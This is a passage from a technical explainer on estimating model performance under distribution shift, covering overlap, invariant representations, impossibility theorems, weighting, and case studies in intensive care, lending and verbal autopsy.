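Analysts can drop the uncovered patients and report the average for the rest. This needs no new assumption, but the average no longer describes the whole target population, so the report should also give m. A clinic that reads "3 percent, for the 80 percent of your patients who resemble trial participants" knows that the figure excludes the other 20 percent.

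Another option is to assume that the same formula holds for covered and uncovered cases. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows how this works for linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the covariates plus noise, with the same coefficients in both domains, a regression on n source cases estimates the coefficients to within about n^(−1/2). Its squared error in the target then exceeds the unavoidable noise by only about 1/n. The formula has to be correct, and the source covariates must vary enough to determine the coefficients. Degtiar and Rose also note that such assumptions can replace positivity.

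A wrong formula can fit well in the source and fail badly outside it. If the source covers only X from 0 to 5 on the earlier curve 1 + X + 0.5X², the best straight line over that range is about 3.5X − 1.1, which is never more than 2.1 away from the curve. At X = 10, however, the line gives 34 and the curve gives 61. With enough source data the analyst could reject the line, but no amount of source data could rule out a formula that follows the curve up to 5 and then bends away from it.

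A weaker assumption limits how fast the average outcome can change with age. If the uncovered patients are all younger than 55, by three years on average, 55-year-olds have a risk of 2 percent, and risk changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per year of age, then the average risk among the uncovered patients is between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. With m = 0.2 and μ = 0.03 as before, the target mean is between 0.0268 and 0.0292, compared with 0.024 to 0.224 without the limit. Doubling the limit doubles the width of the narrower range. Trial data can show that a limit is too strict for ages 55 to 74, but not that it holds for younger patients.

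Knowing only the direction of an effect also helps. If risk never falls with age when the other covariates are equal, the younger patients' risk is at most 2 percent, the risk at age 55, and the target mean is between 0.024 and 0.028. Doctors may find this assumption easier to defend than a particular slope.

### Learned representations in which the domains overlap

Machine learning researchers often try to create overlap by training a neural network to turn X into a representation Z = φ(X). They train it so that Z has nearly the same distribution in both domains and a classifier can still predict the source labels from Z. For example, if source and target photographs differ in lighting, the network might learn to ignore lighting.

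The usual justification is an upper bound that holds for every classifier in a chosen class:

target error ≤ source error + d + λ.

Here d measures how much the covariate distributions differ between the two domains, as far as classifiers in the class can detect, and the analyst can estimate it without target labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves across both domains, and calculating it requires target labels. The analyst trains the model to reduce the source error and d, and hopes that λ stays small.

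Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* in which λ rises from 0 to 1. The source is spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the target from 1 to 2. A classifier that gives label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 elsewhere, is perfect in both. Zhao and colleagues then shift the two domains onto the same interval. The last two rows of the table add another way to align them, which reverses the target interval.

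| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Label is 1 when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
| Sliding: new value z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |
| Flipping: new value z | x + 1 | 2 − x |
| Label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z > 1/2 |

Both representations make the source and target distributions identical, with z spread evenly from 0 to 1. After sliding, source and target cases with the same z have opposite labels, so any classifier gets exactly one of them wrong, and its source and target error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target case wrong after sliding, but gets every one right after flipping. The matched distributions and the source error are the same either way, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which representation to choose.

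Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reach a similar result by dropping a covariate. Source cases fill the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and target cases fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half. The domains match whether the network keeps only the vertical position or only the horizontal position. With the vertical position, a classifier can be perfect in both domains. With the horizontal position, the rule "1 on the left" is perfect in the source and always wrong in the target.

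They trace the failure to conditional independence, which can hold for X but not for Z. When φ maps several values of X to the same z, the outcome distribution at z is an average over those values, weighted by how common each one is in the domain. This problem disappears if φ is invertible, because X can then be recovered from Z. But an invertible φ also keeps covered and uncovered cases apart, so it cannot create overlap. A representation that creates overlap has to merge some covered cases with uncovered ones. This is safe only if the merged cases have the same outcome distribution, which the analyst has to assume because there are no outcome data for the uncovered cases.

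Matching can also do harm when the original domains do overlap. Suppose that 50 percent of source cases and 10 percent of target cases have label 1. If Z has the same distribution in both domains, a classifier based on Z assigns label 1 equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percent. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also allows for imperfect matching:

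source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²,

where D_Y and D_Z are the distances between the domains' distributions of labels and of representations, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. In this example it gives only about 7 percent, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. It gives zero for their sliding example, in which the labels are evenly split in both domains.

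Johansson and colleagues therefore propose penalising target cases that the source does not cover, rather than every difference between the distributions. They compare two pairs of domains, only one of which has a source that covers the target. A standard distance between distributions is larger for the covered pair, although only that pair meets the conditions for identification. Their measure is 0 for the covered pair and 0.33 for the other.

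### What can replace overlap

All these remedies link covered cases to uncovered ones. Let ℓ(x) be the average of h(X, Y) at x, and let F be the set of functions ℓ that the assumptions allow. The target average is identified if any two functions in F that agree on the covered cases also have the same average over the uncovered ones. Overlap guarantees this for every F, because the uncovered cases have probability zero in the target. A correct linear formula can guarantee it without overlap, because two linear functions that agree on a wide enough range agree everywhere. If F contains every function, covered cases provide no information about uncovered ones, so overlap is necessary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) similarly describes a choice between overlap and a known parametric form for the labels.

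*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for physical systems such as power grids. An operator has records of how a grid behaved under past conditions and wants to know whether it will stay within its safety limits under new ones. X describes the conditions, such as demand and weather, and Y is 1 if the grid exceeds a limit. The grid counts as safe if it exceeds a limit in at most a share α of cases. The same grid operates under both the past and the new conditions, so conditional independence holds.

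Their proposition covers any situation in which more than a share α of the new conditions lie outside the old range. They construct two systems that behave identically under all the old conditions. One never exceeds the limit, while the other has an extra force that acts only outside the old range and always pushes it over the limit there. Both obey smooth equations that the model allows. The operator's data have the same distribution in both cases, so any test raises the alarm equally often for the safe system and the unsafe one. A test that raises a false alarm at most 10 percent of the time therefore detects the danger at most 10 percent of the time.

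This applies the earlier interval to a yes-or-no question. With m = 0.2 and no failures under the old conditions, the failure rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and a limit of α = 0.1 falls inside that range.

Zheng and colleagues link the two domains by assuming that a learned representation of the conditions has the same distribution in both domains among safe cases, and also among unsafe cases, so that only the proportion of unsafe cases may change. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) derives guarantees for classifiers from a similar assumption. On data from a simulated power grid, Zheng and colleagues' test raised false alarms 10 percent of the time, as intended, and missed 1 percent of unsafe cases. But they created the new domain by changing the proportion of unstable cases, which guaranteed that the assumption held. On a simulated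 spring and a simulated pendulum, where they shifted the conditions directly, false alarms rose slightly, to 14 and 13 percent.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Two extreme choices of X show the trade-off between overlap and conditional independence. If X is empty, overlap always holds, but conditional independence requires outcomes to have the same distribution in both domains. If X includes the domain indicator S, all cases with the same X come from one domain, so conditional independence always holds but overlap fails completely.

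Realistic choices of X lie in between. Degtiar and Rose give the example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Hospital type may well affect outcomes, which is a reason to include it in X, but no community clinic is a teaching hospital. The analyst therefore has to leave it out and argue that the remaining covariates capture whatever about teaching hospitals affects the outcome.

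Small differences in many covariates can also combine into a large difference between domains. Suppose that 20 independent yes-or-no covariates are each "yes" for 50 percent of source cases and 70 percent of target cases. For each covariate, the density ratio is 1.4 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". These ratios multiply, so a source case with 20 yeses has a weight of 1.4²⁰, or about 840.

The analyst can improve overlap by leaving out covariates that do not help predict the outcome once the other covariates are known. For example, distance from the nearest trial centre probably differs greatly between participants and other smokers. If it adds no information about lung cancer beyond the other covariates, including it makes the weights more extreme without making conditional independence more plausible. Covariates that strongly predict both the outcome and the domain are harder to handle, because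 including them reduces overlap and leaving them out makes conditional independence less plausible.

### Weak overlap: identified but hard to estimate

In the example with 20 covariates, overlap holds and the target average is identified. The trouble is precision, because a few source cases with very large weights dominate the estimate. Analysts often measure this by the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

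n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In large samples, the effective sample size is about n / E_P[w²]. The weights in the smoking example were 0.625 for 80 percent of the source and 2.5 for the rest, so E_P[w²] is 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.56, and 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 640. For a covariate split 50–50 in the source and 70–30 in the target, E_P[w²] is 1.16. The values for independent covariates multiply, so 10,000 source cases have an effective sample size of about 510 with 20 such covariates and about 26 with 40.

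A bounded density ratio limits how far the effective sample size can fall. If w never exceeds B, then E_P[w²] is at most B × E_P[w] = B, so the effective sample size is at least n/B. If B is 10, a sample of 10,000 cases has an effective size of at least 1,000.

Without a bound on the density ratio, the effective sample size as a fraction of n can approach zero as n grows, even when overlap holds. For example, suppose a covariate is uniform between 0 and 1 in the target but has density 2x in the source, so source data are sparse near 0. The density ratio is 1/(2x), which is finite for every x above 0, but the average of its square over the source is infinite. The weighted estimate still approaches the right answer as the sample grows. But unless the losses shrink near 0, its variance is infinite, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

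Capping the weights at 10 in this example gives the 10,000 cases an effective sample size of about 5,400. It also discards 2.5 percent of the total weight, so the estimated average of a loss that ranges from 0 to 1 could be up to 0.025 too low. The discarded weight acts like an uncovered share of m = 0.025, which the analyst accepts in return for a stable estimate.

### Impossibility theorems for learning

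Machine learning theorists usually ask for more than identification. They want a method that finds a good classifier for the target domain from a limited sample, and a single sample size that is enough for every pair of domains satisfying the assumptions.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider three assumptions:

- covariate shift
- similar covariate distributions, meaning a small d in the upper bound above
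- a classifier in the chosen class that does well in both domains, meaning a small λ

Earlier work had shown that small d and small λ together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either. If either is missing, then for any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies the remaining assumptions but gives the method at least an even chance of a target error of 50 percent or more.

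The proof that small λ is necessary uses points spaced equally along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target. Any interval contains almost the same share of each domain's points, so classifiers that divide the line at a threshold cannot separate the domains well. But the target points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because the domains share no points at which their labels could differ. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

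To show that small d is necessary, they use thresholds that assign label 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The source has label 1 everywhere except on a stretch of zeros that covers 2 percent of the line and ends 1 percent before its right-hand end. The target lies in that final 1 percent, where source and target again occupy alternating points. If the target labels are 1, a threshold at the far right is perfect in the target and errs on 2 percent of the source. If they are 0, a threshold just before the stretch of zeros is perfect in the target and errs on 1 percent of the source. In either case some threshold does well on both source and target, but there is no way to tell from the data which one.

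Both constructions violate overlap, so they don't contradict the identification theorem. Ben-David and colleagues add that giving the uncovered points a tiny probability in the source would restore overlap without changing the phenomenon. The target labels would then be identified, since an unlimited source sample would eventually include those points. But if their total probability is one in a billion, a sample of a million source cases has at most a 0.1 percent chance of including any of them. For any larger sample, one can choose a probability small enough to keep that chance as low.

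They also describe two tasks with the same training data. Weighting lowers the target error from 100 percent to nearly zero in the first task and raises it from zero to nearly 100 percent in the second. In the second task, source and target cases with the same covariates have opposite labels, which violates conditional independence, so the example shows the risk of weighting when that assumption is false.

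### When the density ratio is small but unknown

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a more surprising result, because their example has strong overlap. The example randomly splits N combinations of covariates into two halves, with label 0 for all cases in one half and label 1 for all cases in the other. The source is spread evenly over all N combinations, and the target is spread evenly over one half. The density ratio is 2 in that half and 0 in the other, and conditional independence holds. The learner knows that all target cases share one label and only has to find out which label it is.

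Because the split is random, a labelled source case helps only if a target case has exactly the same covariates. If there are N possible combinations of covariates, a source case and a target case match with probability 1/N, so s source cases and t target cases produce st/N matches on average. Forty yes-or-no covariates make about 1.1 trillion combinations, so with 100,000 cases from each domain, the chance of even one match is below 1 percent.

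*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives the general bound. To achieve a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the two samples together need at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 790 cases with 20 yes-or-no covariates and about 810,000 with 40. Most of these can be unlabelled target cases, which are often easy to collect. The number of matches depends on the product of s and t, so a very large unlabelled sample can make up for a small labelled one.

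The same example shows that estimating a model's target risk can be as hard as learning a model. A model that always predicts 0 has a target error of either 0 or 100 percent. That error is identified, and an analyst who knew the density ratio could work it out from a single source case. Estimating it is hard because the analyst has to learn the density ratio from samples that almost never coincide. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it is calculated as if the weights were known.

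Analysts avoid the problem by assuming structure. Morrison and colleagues' logistic regression, for example, assumes that the log-odds of belonging to the target are a weighted sum of the model's terms. This let them learn about one combination of covariates from many others. In Ben-David and Urner's example, the split is random, so there is no such pattern.

If the source density is everywhere at least C times the target density, any classifier's target error is at most its source error divided by C. With C = 0.1, a source error of 0.5 percent guarantees a target error of at most 5 percent, without any target data. But a source error of 20 percent gives a limit of 200 percent, which guarantees nothing. Ben-David notes this drawback for problems in which even the best classifier makes errors.

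### Measuring transfer without a density ratio

The density ratio compares the domains one point at a time. But if nearby cases have similar outcomes, the source only needs cases near each target case. Suppose a drug's dose varies continuously in the source, while every target patient takes exactly 70 milligrams. The probability of a dose of exactly 70 milligrams in the source is zero, so overlap fails and there is no density ratio. Many source patients may still have taken between 69 and 71 milligrams.

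Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, measures this with a transfer exponent γ. For some constant c, every target point x and every radius r up to 1 must satisfy

P(cases within r of x) ≥ c × r^γ × Q(cases within r of x).

If γ is 0, the source has a fixed fraction of the target's density at every scale. The larger γ is, the faster source cases thin out as one zooms in on the target. In the drug example, γ is typically 1 because the target has one dimension fewer than the source. It is also 1 for the source with density 2x, where the density ratio has no upper bound. Like overlap, and unlike most distances between distributions, γ can change when the source and target are swapped.

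Kpotufe also gives the best possible rate of learning for smooth problems. At that rate, n source cases are worth about n^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/a)) labelled target cases, ignoring constants. Here a measures how smoothly outcomes vary with covariates, and d₀ grows with the number of dimensions. With one covariate spread roughly evenly in the target and a = 1, d₀ is 3. Then 10,000 source cases are worth about 1,000 labelled target cases if γ = 1, but only about 100 if γ = 3.

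Kpotufe concludes that unlabelled target data improve these rates only by constant factors, while Ben-David and Urner prove that such data can be essential. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. When outcomes vary smoothly, a learner can rely on nearby source cases wherever the target turns out to be. In the random-split example, nearness is uninformative, and the learner needs target cases to find out which half matters.

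Even with smoothness, error guarantees weaken as the number of covariates grows. Ben-David gives a guarantee for the simple method of copying the label of the nearest source case. With n cases and k covariates, part of the error limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(k+1)). For 10,000 cases, this factor is 0.01 with one covariate and 0.40 with nine, the number in the lung cancer model. Halving it with nine covariates takes 1,024 times as many cases.

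*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines another measure, the modulus δ(ε). It is the worst target error among classifiers in a given class whose source error is at most ε, with both errors measured relative to the best classifier in the class. If δ(0) is above zero, a classifier can be as good as possible in the source and still do badly in the target, so no amount of source data is guaranteed to be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' example before any sliding or flipping, δ(0) is 0.5 for classifiers that give label 1 within a single interval. A classifier whose interval ends at 0 can be perfect in the source but miss every target case with label 1. Because the modulus includes target errors, an analyst cannot calculate it from source labels alone without assumptions that limit it.

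These theorems mostly concern the worst case, and the hardest examples may be rare in practice. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead assign probabilities to possible combinations of source, target and labelling rule, and study the average error. The best method then chooses the most probable label for each target case, given the data. On the alternating points, if the two labellings of the target are equally likely, no method can have an expected error below 50 percent. If past experience suggests that neighbouring points share a label in 95 percent of such tasks, a learner that copies the neighbouring labels has an expected error of 5 percent. The probabilities link the covered cases to the uncovered ones, and the analyst must justify them from experience with other tasks because the data from this task cannot justify them.

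## Intensive care records: a check against outcomes that were held back

Researchers can test an estimate of target risk by hiding outcomes they already have for the target domain, making the estimate without them, and comparing it with the true figure. Ulichney and Coston (2026) run such a test in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, using data from patients in US intensive care units. They used real covariates but simulated the hidden outcomes, because nobody knows what a laboratory test would have shown in patients who never had it. Test results are also missing for some patients at the source hospital, so their method has to handle missing outcomes in both domains.

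### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, in only some patients. If a model predicts which patients have high troponin, the hospital can check its predictions only for those who were tested. Lenders have a similar problem, because they can observe repayment only from applicants they lend to. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

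Selection adds a second missing-data problem to the change of domain. In the lung cancer example, the average loss among trial participants was a fair estimate of the source risk. But tested patients may differ from other patients in their own hospital as well as from those in the target hospital, so their average loss may not be a fair estimate of the risk in either hospital.

Let R equal 1 if a source patient's outcome is on record and 0 if it is not, and let π(x) be the probability that R = 1 for a source patient with covariates x. Ulichney and Coston make four assumptions:

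1. Covariates explain selection. Among source patients with the same covariates, those with and without recorded outcomes have the same outcome distribution (Y ⊥ R given X, within the source).
2. Covariate shift holds between the two hospitals.
3. Every kind of source patient has a chance of being labelled, with π(x) above some fixed ε greater than zero.
4. The density ratio w(x) never exceeds a fixed bound C.

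The first and third assumptions are again conditional independence and overlap, now between tested and untested patients in one hospital. They are often hard to satisfy together. If a computer orders a test for every patient over 60 and nobody else, age fully explains who gets tested, but π is zero for everyone else, so overlap fails. Doctors using their own judgement will test some patients of every age, but they may also respond to signs missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks, and then conditional independence fails.

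### A weight for the domain and a weight for selection

In the derivation, L is the model's loss on a patient and ℓ₁(x) is the average loss among source patients with covariates x and a recorded outcome.

1. E_Q[L] = E_Q[ E_P[L given X] ], by covariate shift, as in the earlier proof.
2. = E_Q[ ℓ₁(X) ]. Since covariates explain selection, tested patients have the same average loss as all source patients like them. The third assumption ensures that some such patients had the test.
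3. = E_P[ w(X) ℓ₁(X) ], because the density ratio exists.
4. = E_P[ w(X) × (R / π(X)) × L ]. Only a fraction π(x) of source patients with covariates x have recorded outcomes, so the average of R × L among them is π(x)ℓ₁(x). Dividing by π(x) gives ℓ₁(x).

Suppose the source hospital has 600 younger and 400 older patients. Its doctors test half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones. At the target hospital, 30 percent of patients are in the younger group and 70 percent are in the older group.

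| | Tested | Average loss | Domain weight w | Selection weight 1/π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 300 of 600 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Older | 40 of 400 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 10 | 17.5 |

The true target risk is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24. The analyst can estimate it with a weighted average of the tested patients' losses, but only one set of weights gives the right answer.

| Weights | Estimate |
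|---|---|
| None | 0.124 |
| Selection only | 0.180 |
| Domain only | 0.164 |
| Both | 0.240 |

Correcting for selection alone gives the source hospital's risk. Correcting for the domain alone gives a figure that is wrong for both hospitals, because older patients are still underrepresented. Using both weights removes the bias but reduces precision, because the 340 tested patients then have an effective sample size of only about 80. If the hospital had tested all 1,000 patients, the effective sample size would have been about 730.

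An analyst could get the same answer more simply by discarding the untested patients, treating the tested ones as the whole source, and using the single-weight formula from the lung cancer example. This works because w/π is proportional to a patient group's share of the target hospital divided by its share of the *tested* source patients. Older patients make up 70 percent of the target and 11.8 percent of those tested, a ratio of 5.95. For younger patients the ratio is 0.34. The first ratio is 17.5 times the second, as in the table. The untested patients are still useful because they let the analyst model doctors' testing decisions separately from the differences between hospitals.

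### The test on the eICU database

The eICU database contains records of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. Ulichney and Coston used hospital 208, a large non-teaching hospital in the South, as the source because its patients were about average in age and ethnicity. They chose three target hospitals that differed from it. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 had more white patients, and hospital 283 had older patients and more patients of unknown or "other" ethnicity. The 26 covariates described age band, sex, ethnicity, type of unit, height, weight and body mass index.

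The simulated yes-or-no outcome depended mainly on age. Under the formula used, a patient of average weight and body mass index has a 50 percent chance of the outcome below age 60, 92 percent between 60 and 79, and 98 percent between 80 and 89. Outcomes are therefore hardest to predict for patients under 60. Even a model that gave every patient the true probability would have an average absolute error of 0.50 for this group, compared with 0.14 for patients between 60 and 79.

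Ulichney and Coston trained a model on 1,095 patients from hospital 208 and kept another 730 from the same hospital for evaluation. They hid about 70 percent of the outcomes in the evaluation group and all the outcomes in the target hospitals. Across eight settings, they made the chance of a recorded outcome depend increasingly on age, with patients over 80 the least likely to have one. They ran each setting 20 times. Because they knew every patient's outcome probability, they could calculate the model's true average error in each hospital.

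Their main estimator uses both weights together with a model of the loss, in the doubly robust form described for lung cancer. They compared it with three others:

- a plug-in estimator, which uses both weights but no loss model
- a domain-only estimator, which is Morrison and colleagues' doubly robust method with weights that compare the target with all source patients, although only tested patients supply losses
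- a selection-only estimator, which corrects for testing decisions and so estimates the source hospital's risk

The main estimator had the least bias in all three target hospitals. The domain-only estimator was too high in each of them, and more so as selection became stronger. This upward bias is expected because the patients most likely to have recorded outcomes were those whose outcomes were harder to predict. The selection-only estimator was roughly unbiased when hospital 208 was also the target, but not in the other hospitals.

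The results were closer for root mean squared error, which combines bias with variation between runs. The domain-only estimator did about as well as the main one in hospital 443, and the selection-only estimator did about as well in hospital 199. In hospital 283 the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. Ulichney and Coston plot these errors but don't give exact figures. The main estimator did well in both 443 and 199, which is an advantage because an analyst without target outcomes would not know which single correction to choose.

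The domain-only estimator was harder to beat than the small example might suggest, because it includes a loss model fitted to tested patients, which can compensate for wrong weights. The selection was also fairly mild. In the strongest setting, the published formula gives patients in their eighties roughly a 25 percent chance of a recorded outcome, compared with 31 percent for patients under 80. Selection is much stronger when doctors order a test mainly when they suspect a disease.

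Ulichney and Coston also applied the estimators to real laboratory results, such as whether troponin was above 1.0 nanograms per millilitre within 24 hours of admission. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, the selection-only estimates in hospitals 443 and 199 were well below those from the main estimator. Without the true values, they could not check which estimates were right. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because the covariates included demographics and admission details but not the symptoms that lead doctors to order a BNP test. Among patients with the same covariates, those tested are probably more likely to have high BNP than those not tested.

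### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

The eICU simulation guaranteed that the first two assumptions held, because the same formula generated outcomes in every hospital and testing depended only on recorded covariates. Ulichney and Coston therefore violated each assumption in turn, using artificial data unrelated to the eICU patients.

| Assumption | How they broke it | Result |
|---|---|---|
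| Covariates explain selection | An unrecorded variable affected both testing and outcomes | Bias grew for every estimator. The two that use both weights did best under mild and moderate violations |
| Covariate shift | Average outcomes changed in the target only | Bias grew for every estimator. The two that use both weights did best |
| Positive chance of a label | Nobody in one extreme part of the source had a recorded outcome | Only the selection-only estimator became biased |
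| Bounded density ratio | Some target cases came from a region with few source cases | The main estimator had the least bias and the lowest error |

The second row follows from the formula, which uses no target outcomes. Suppose the model's predictions for some kind of case are 1 unit too low on average in the source, and the average outcome for such cases is 0.5 units higher in the target. The squared error due to this gap rises from 1 to 2.25, but the data available to the estimator stay the same.

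The third result probably reflects where the gap was. Only the selection-only estimator averages over the whole source, so it alone would be affected if the target had few cases in that region. The formula needs π(x) to be positive only for cases that occur in the target, a weaker condition than Ulichney and Coston assume. Their fourth assumption is also stronger than identification requires. Some of their basic simulations violate it, because the covariates in the two domains have normal distributions with different means, and the ratio of two such densities with equal spread is unbounded.

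### Loans approved at random

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked their estimates of a credit-scoring model's performance against real outcomes. The lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans to people it would normally have rejected. About 66 percent of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39 percent of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues used data on the accepted applicants to estimate how well the model would perform among all applicants, then compared the estimates with its performance on the random loans. The comparison tests corrections for selection within one country and lender.

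| Method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Weighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Adapted doubly robust | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Simulated outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and the last column concerns the share of bad loans among applicants the model would accept. Weighting gave almost no benefit overall, and the doubly robust estimator did worse than no correction. Kozodoi and colleagues think the estimator did poorly partly because losses were hard to predict from 2,409 covariates and partly because they had to change the method to fit lending.

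Lack of overlap is another likely reason. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so recorded covariates plausibly explained its decisions. But if the lender rejected every applicant above some risk score, no weighting of accepted applicants could represent those it rejected. The most accurate method used default probabilities from an earlier scoring model to draw random outcomes for rejected applicants, then averaged the results over many draws. Instead of overlap, this method assumes that the earlier model's probabilities are roughly right for rejected applicants. In simulations, it became less accurate as those probabilities got worse.

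### What a successful check supports

Suppose researchers have real target outcomes and hide them. With unlimited data, the difference between the two-weight estimate and the true target risk is

E_Q[ ℓ₁(X) − E_Q(L given X) ].

If the difference is far from zero, at least one assumption is false. The difference can also be near zero when an assumption is false, because errors for different kinds of patients can cancel. Suppose the loss for younger patients is 0.05 lower in the target than in the source, and the loss for older patients is 0.05 higher. If the target has equal numbers of each, the estimate will be exactly right. In another hospital with the same losses but 80 percent older patients, the estimate will be 0.03 too low.

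A failed check also doesn't show whether selection or the change of hospital caused the failure. Random labelling can distinguish the two causes. If the source hospital tests a random sample of patients regardless of symptoms, it can check the first assumption without target data, much as Monedo's random loans allowed. Outcomes from a random sample of target patients can then test covariate shift.

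*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports a larger comparison with real outcomes, covering more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. Of the methods compared, PAPE gave the closest estimates of accuracy and AUC. Kivimäki warns that it may fail without overlap or conditional independence. Conditional independence may often fail, since Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) note in *Beyond Reweighting* that recent empirical studies often found that adjusting for observed covariates was not enough.

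Intensive care records would allow a similar test, because deaths in hospital are recorded whether or not a doctor orders a test. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used deaths in the eICU database to evaluate models moved between ten hospitals. The median AUC in the new hospital was 0.80, but models trained in one of the hospitals lost a median of 0.087 when moved elsewhere. The distance between two hospitals' data distributions was only weakly correlated with the change in performance. Researchers could hide the deaths in each hospital in turn, estimate the model's risk there, and count how often the estimate was close.

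Using that count to predict success in the next hospital also assumes that the hospital resembles those already tested. Its patients could have different outcomes from patients with the same covariates elsewhere, and the earlier checks would not have detected this. Hospitals vary widely. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reports changes in AUC from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391 when the models it reviewed were applied to new data. All the eICU hospitals also belonged to one provider's telehealth programme, so success in all of them would be weaker evidence about a hospital outside it.

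## Causes of death from interviews: when the mix of outcomes shifts

Medical staff certify the cause of fewer than a third of the world's deaths, according to *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (King and Lu, 2008). Many countries fill the gap with verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the symptoms before death and a computer program assigns a cause. Analysts then add up the results to estimate each cause's share of deaths. Researchers can test such a program on deaths whose cause doctors have established, often in hospitals. Health agencies then use it for deaths in the community, where causes occur in different proportions.

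Here X is the set of reported symptoms and Y is the cause of death. Conditional independence of Y and S given X is a poor assumption, because a reported cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia where pneumonia is more common. King and Lu instead assume label shift, meaning that each cause produces the same distribution of reported symptoms in both domains and only the share of deaths from each cause differs.

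### Newborn deaths in Mozambique

Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, applied a correction based on this assumption to data from a national surveillance programme in Mozambique. The target data were interviews about 1,192 babies who died before 28 days of age and 2,812 older children who died before age five.

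The source data came from Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance (CHAMPS) network sites in seven countries. For 1,379 newborns and 1,080 older children, an expert panel had determined the cause of death from tissue samples, laboratory tests and medical records, and relatives had given an interview. *Introducing Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling to Ascertain Cause of Death* describes CHAMPS sites as covering communities as well as hospitals, but this kind of sampling takes place mostly in selected hospitals.

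Pramanik and colleagues combined three programs. For newborns, the correction changed the leading cause of death from prematurity to infection.

| Cause | Before correction | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, meningitis and other infections | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |

The change is large because the programs miss most infection deaths. The researchers estimate that in Mozambique the programs attribute 20 to 37 percent of these deaths to complications during birth and another 20 to 34 percent to prematurity. Among older children, the correction raised the share of deaths attributed to malaria and lowered the share attributed to pneumonia.

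### Solving for the true shares

Let Ŷ be the cause that the program assigns. The share of community deaths assigned to cause j is

Q(Ŷ = j) = Σᵢ Q(Ŷ = j given Y = i) Q(Y = i) = Σᵢ P(Ŷ = j given Y = i) Q(Y = i).

The first step splits the deaths by true cause. The second uses label shift, the assumption that each cause produces the same symptoms in both domains. Since the program always gives the same answer for the same symptoms, it then makes the same errors on each cause in both domains.

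In matrix form this is r = Cq. The vector r holds the predicted shares, which the analyst can count in the target, and q holds the true shares. C is the confusion matrix, which the analyst estimates from source data. Each column lists how often the program assigns each possible answer to deaths from one true cause. The equation has only one solution for q if C has full column rank, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others.

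Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the program flags 85 percent of true cases and 10 percent of other cases. If it flags 25 percent of the target, the true share q satisfies

0.25 = 0.85q + 0.10(1 − q), so q = (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.20.

The program reports 25 percent instead of 20 because it misses 3 percentage points of true cases and adds 8 points of false ones.

If both rates were 10 percent, the program would flag 10 percent of any population, and the formula would give 0/0. If the rates were nearly equal, at 15 and 10 percent, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by 20 points, compared with 1.3 points in the original example. The software described in *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a predicted cause uncorrected by default if the program's rate of assigning it varies by less than 10 percentage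 points across the true causes.

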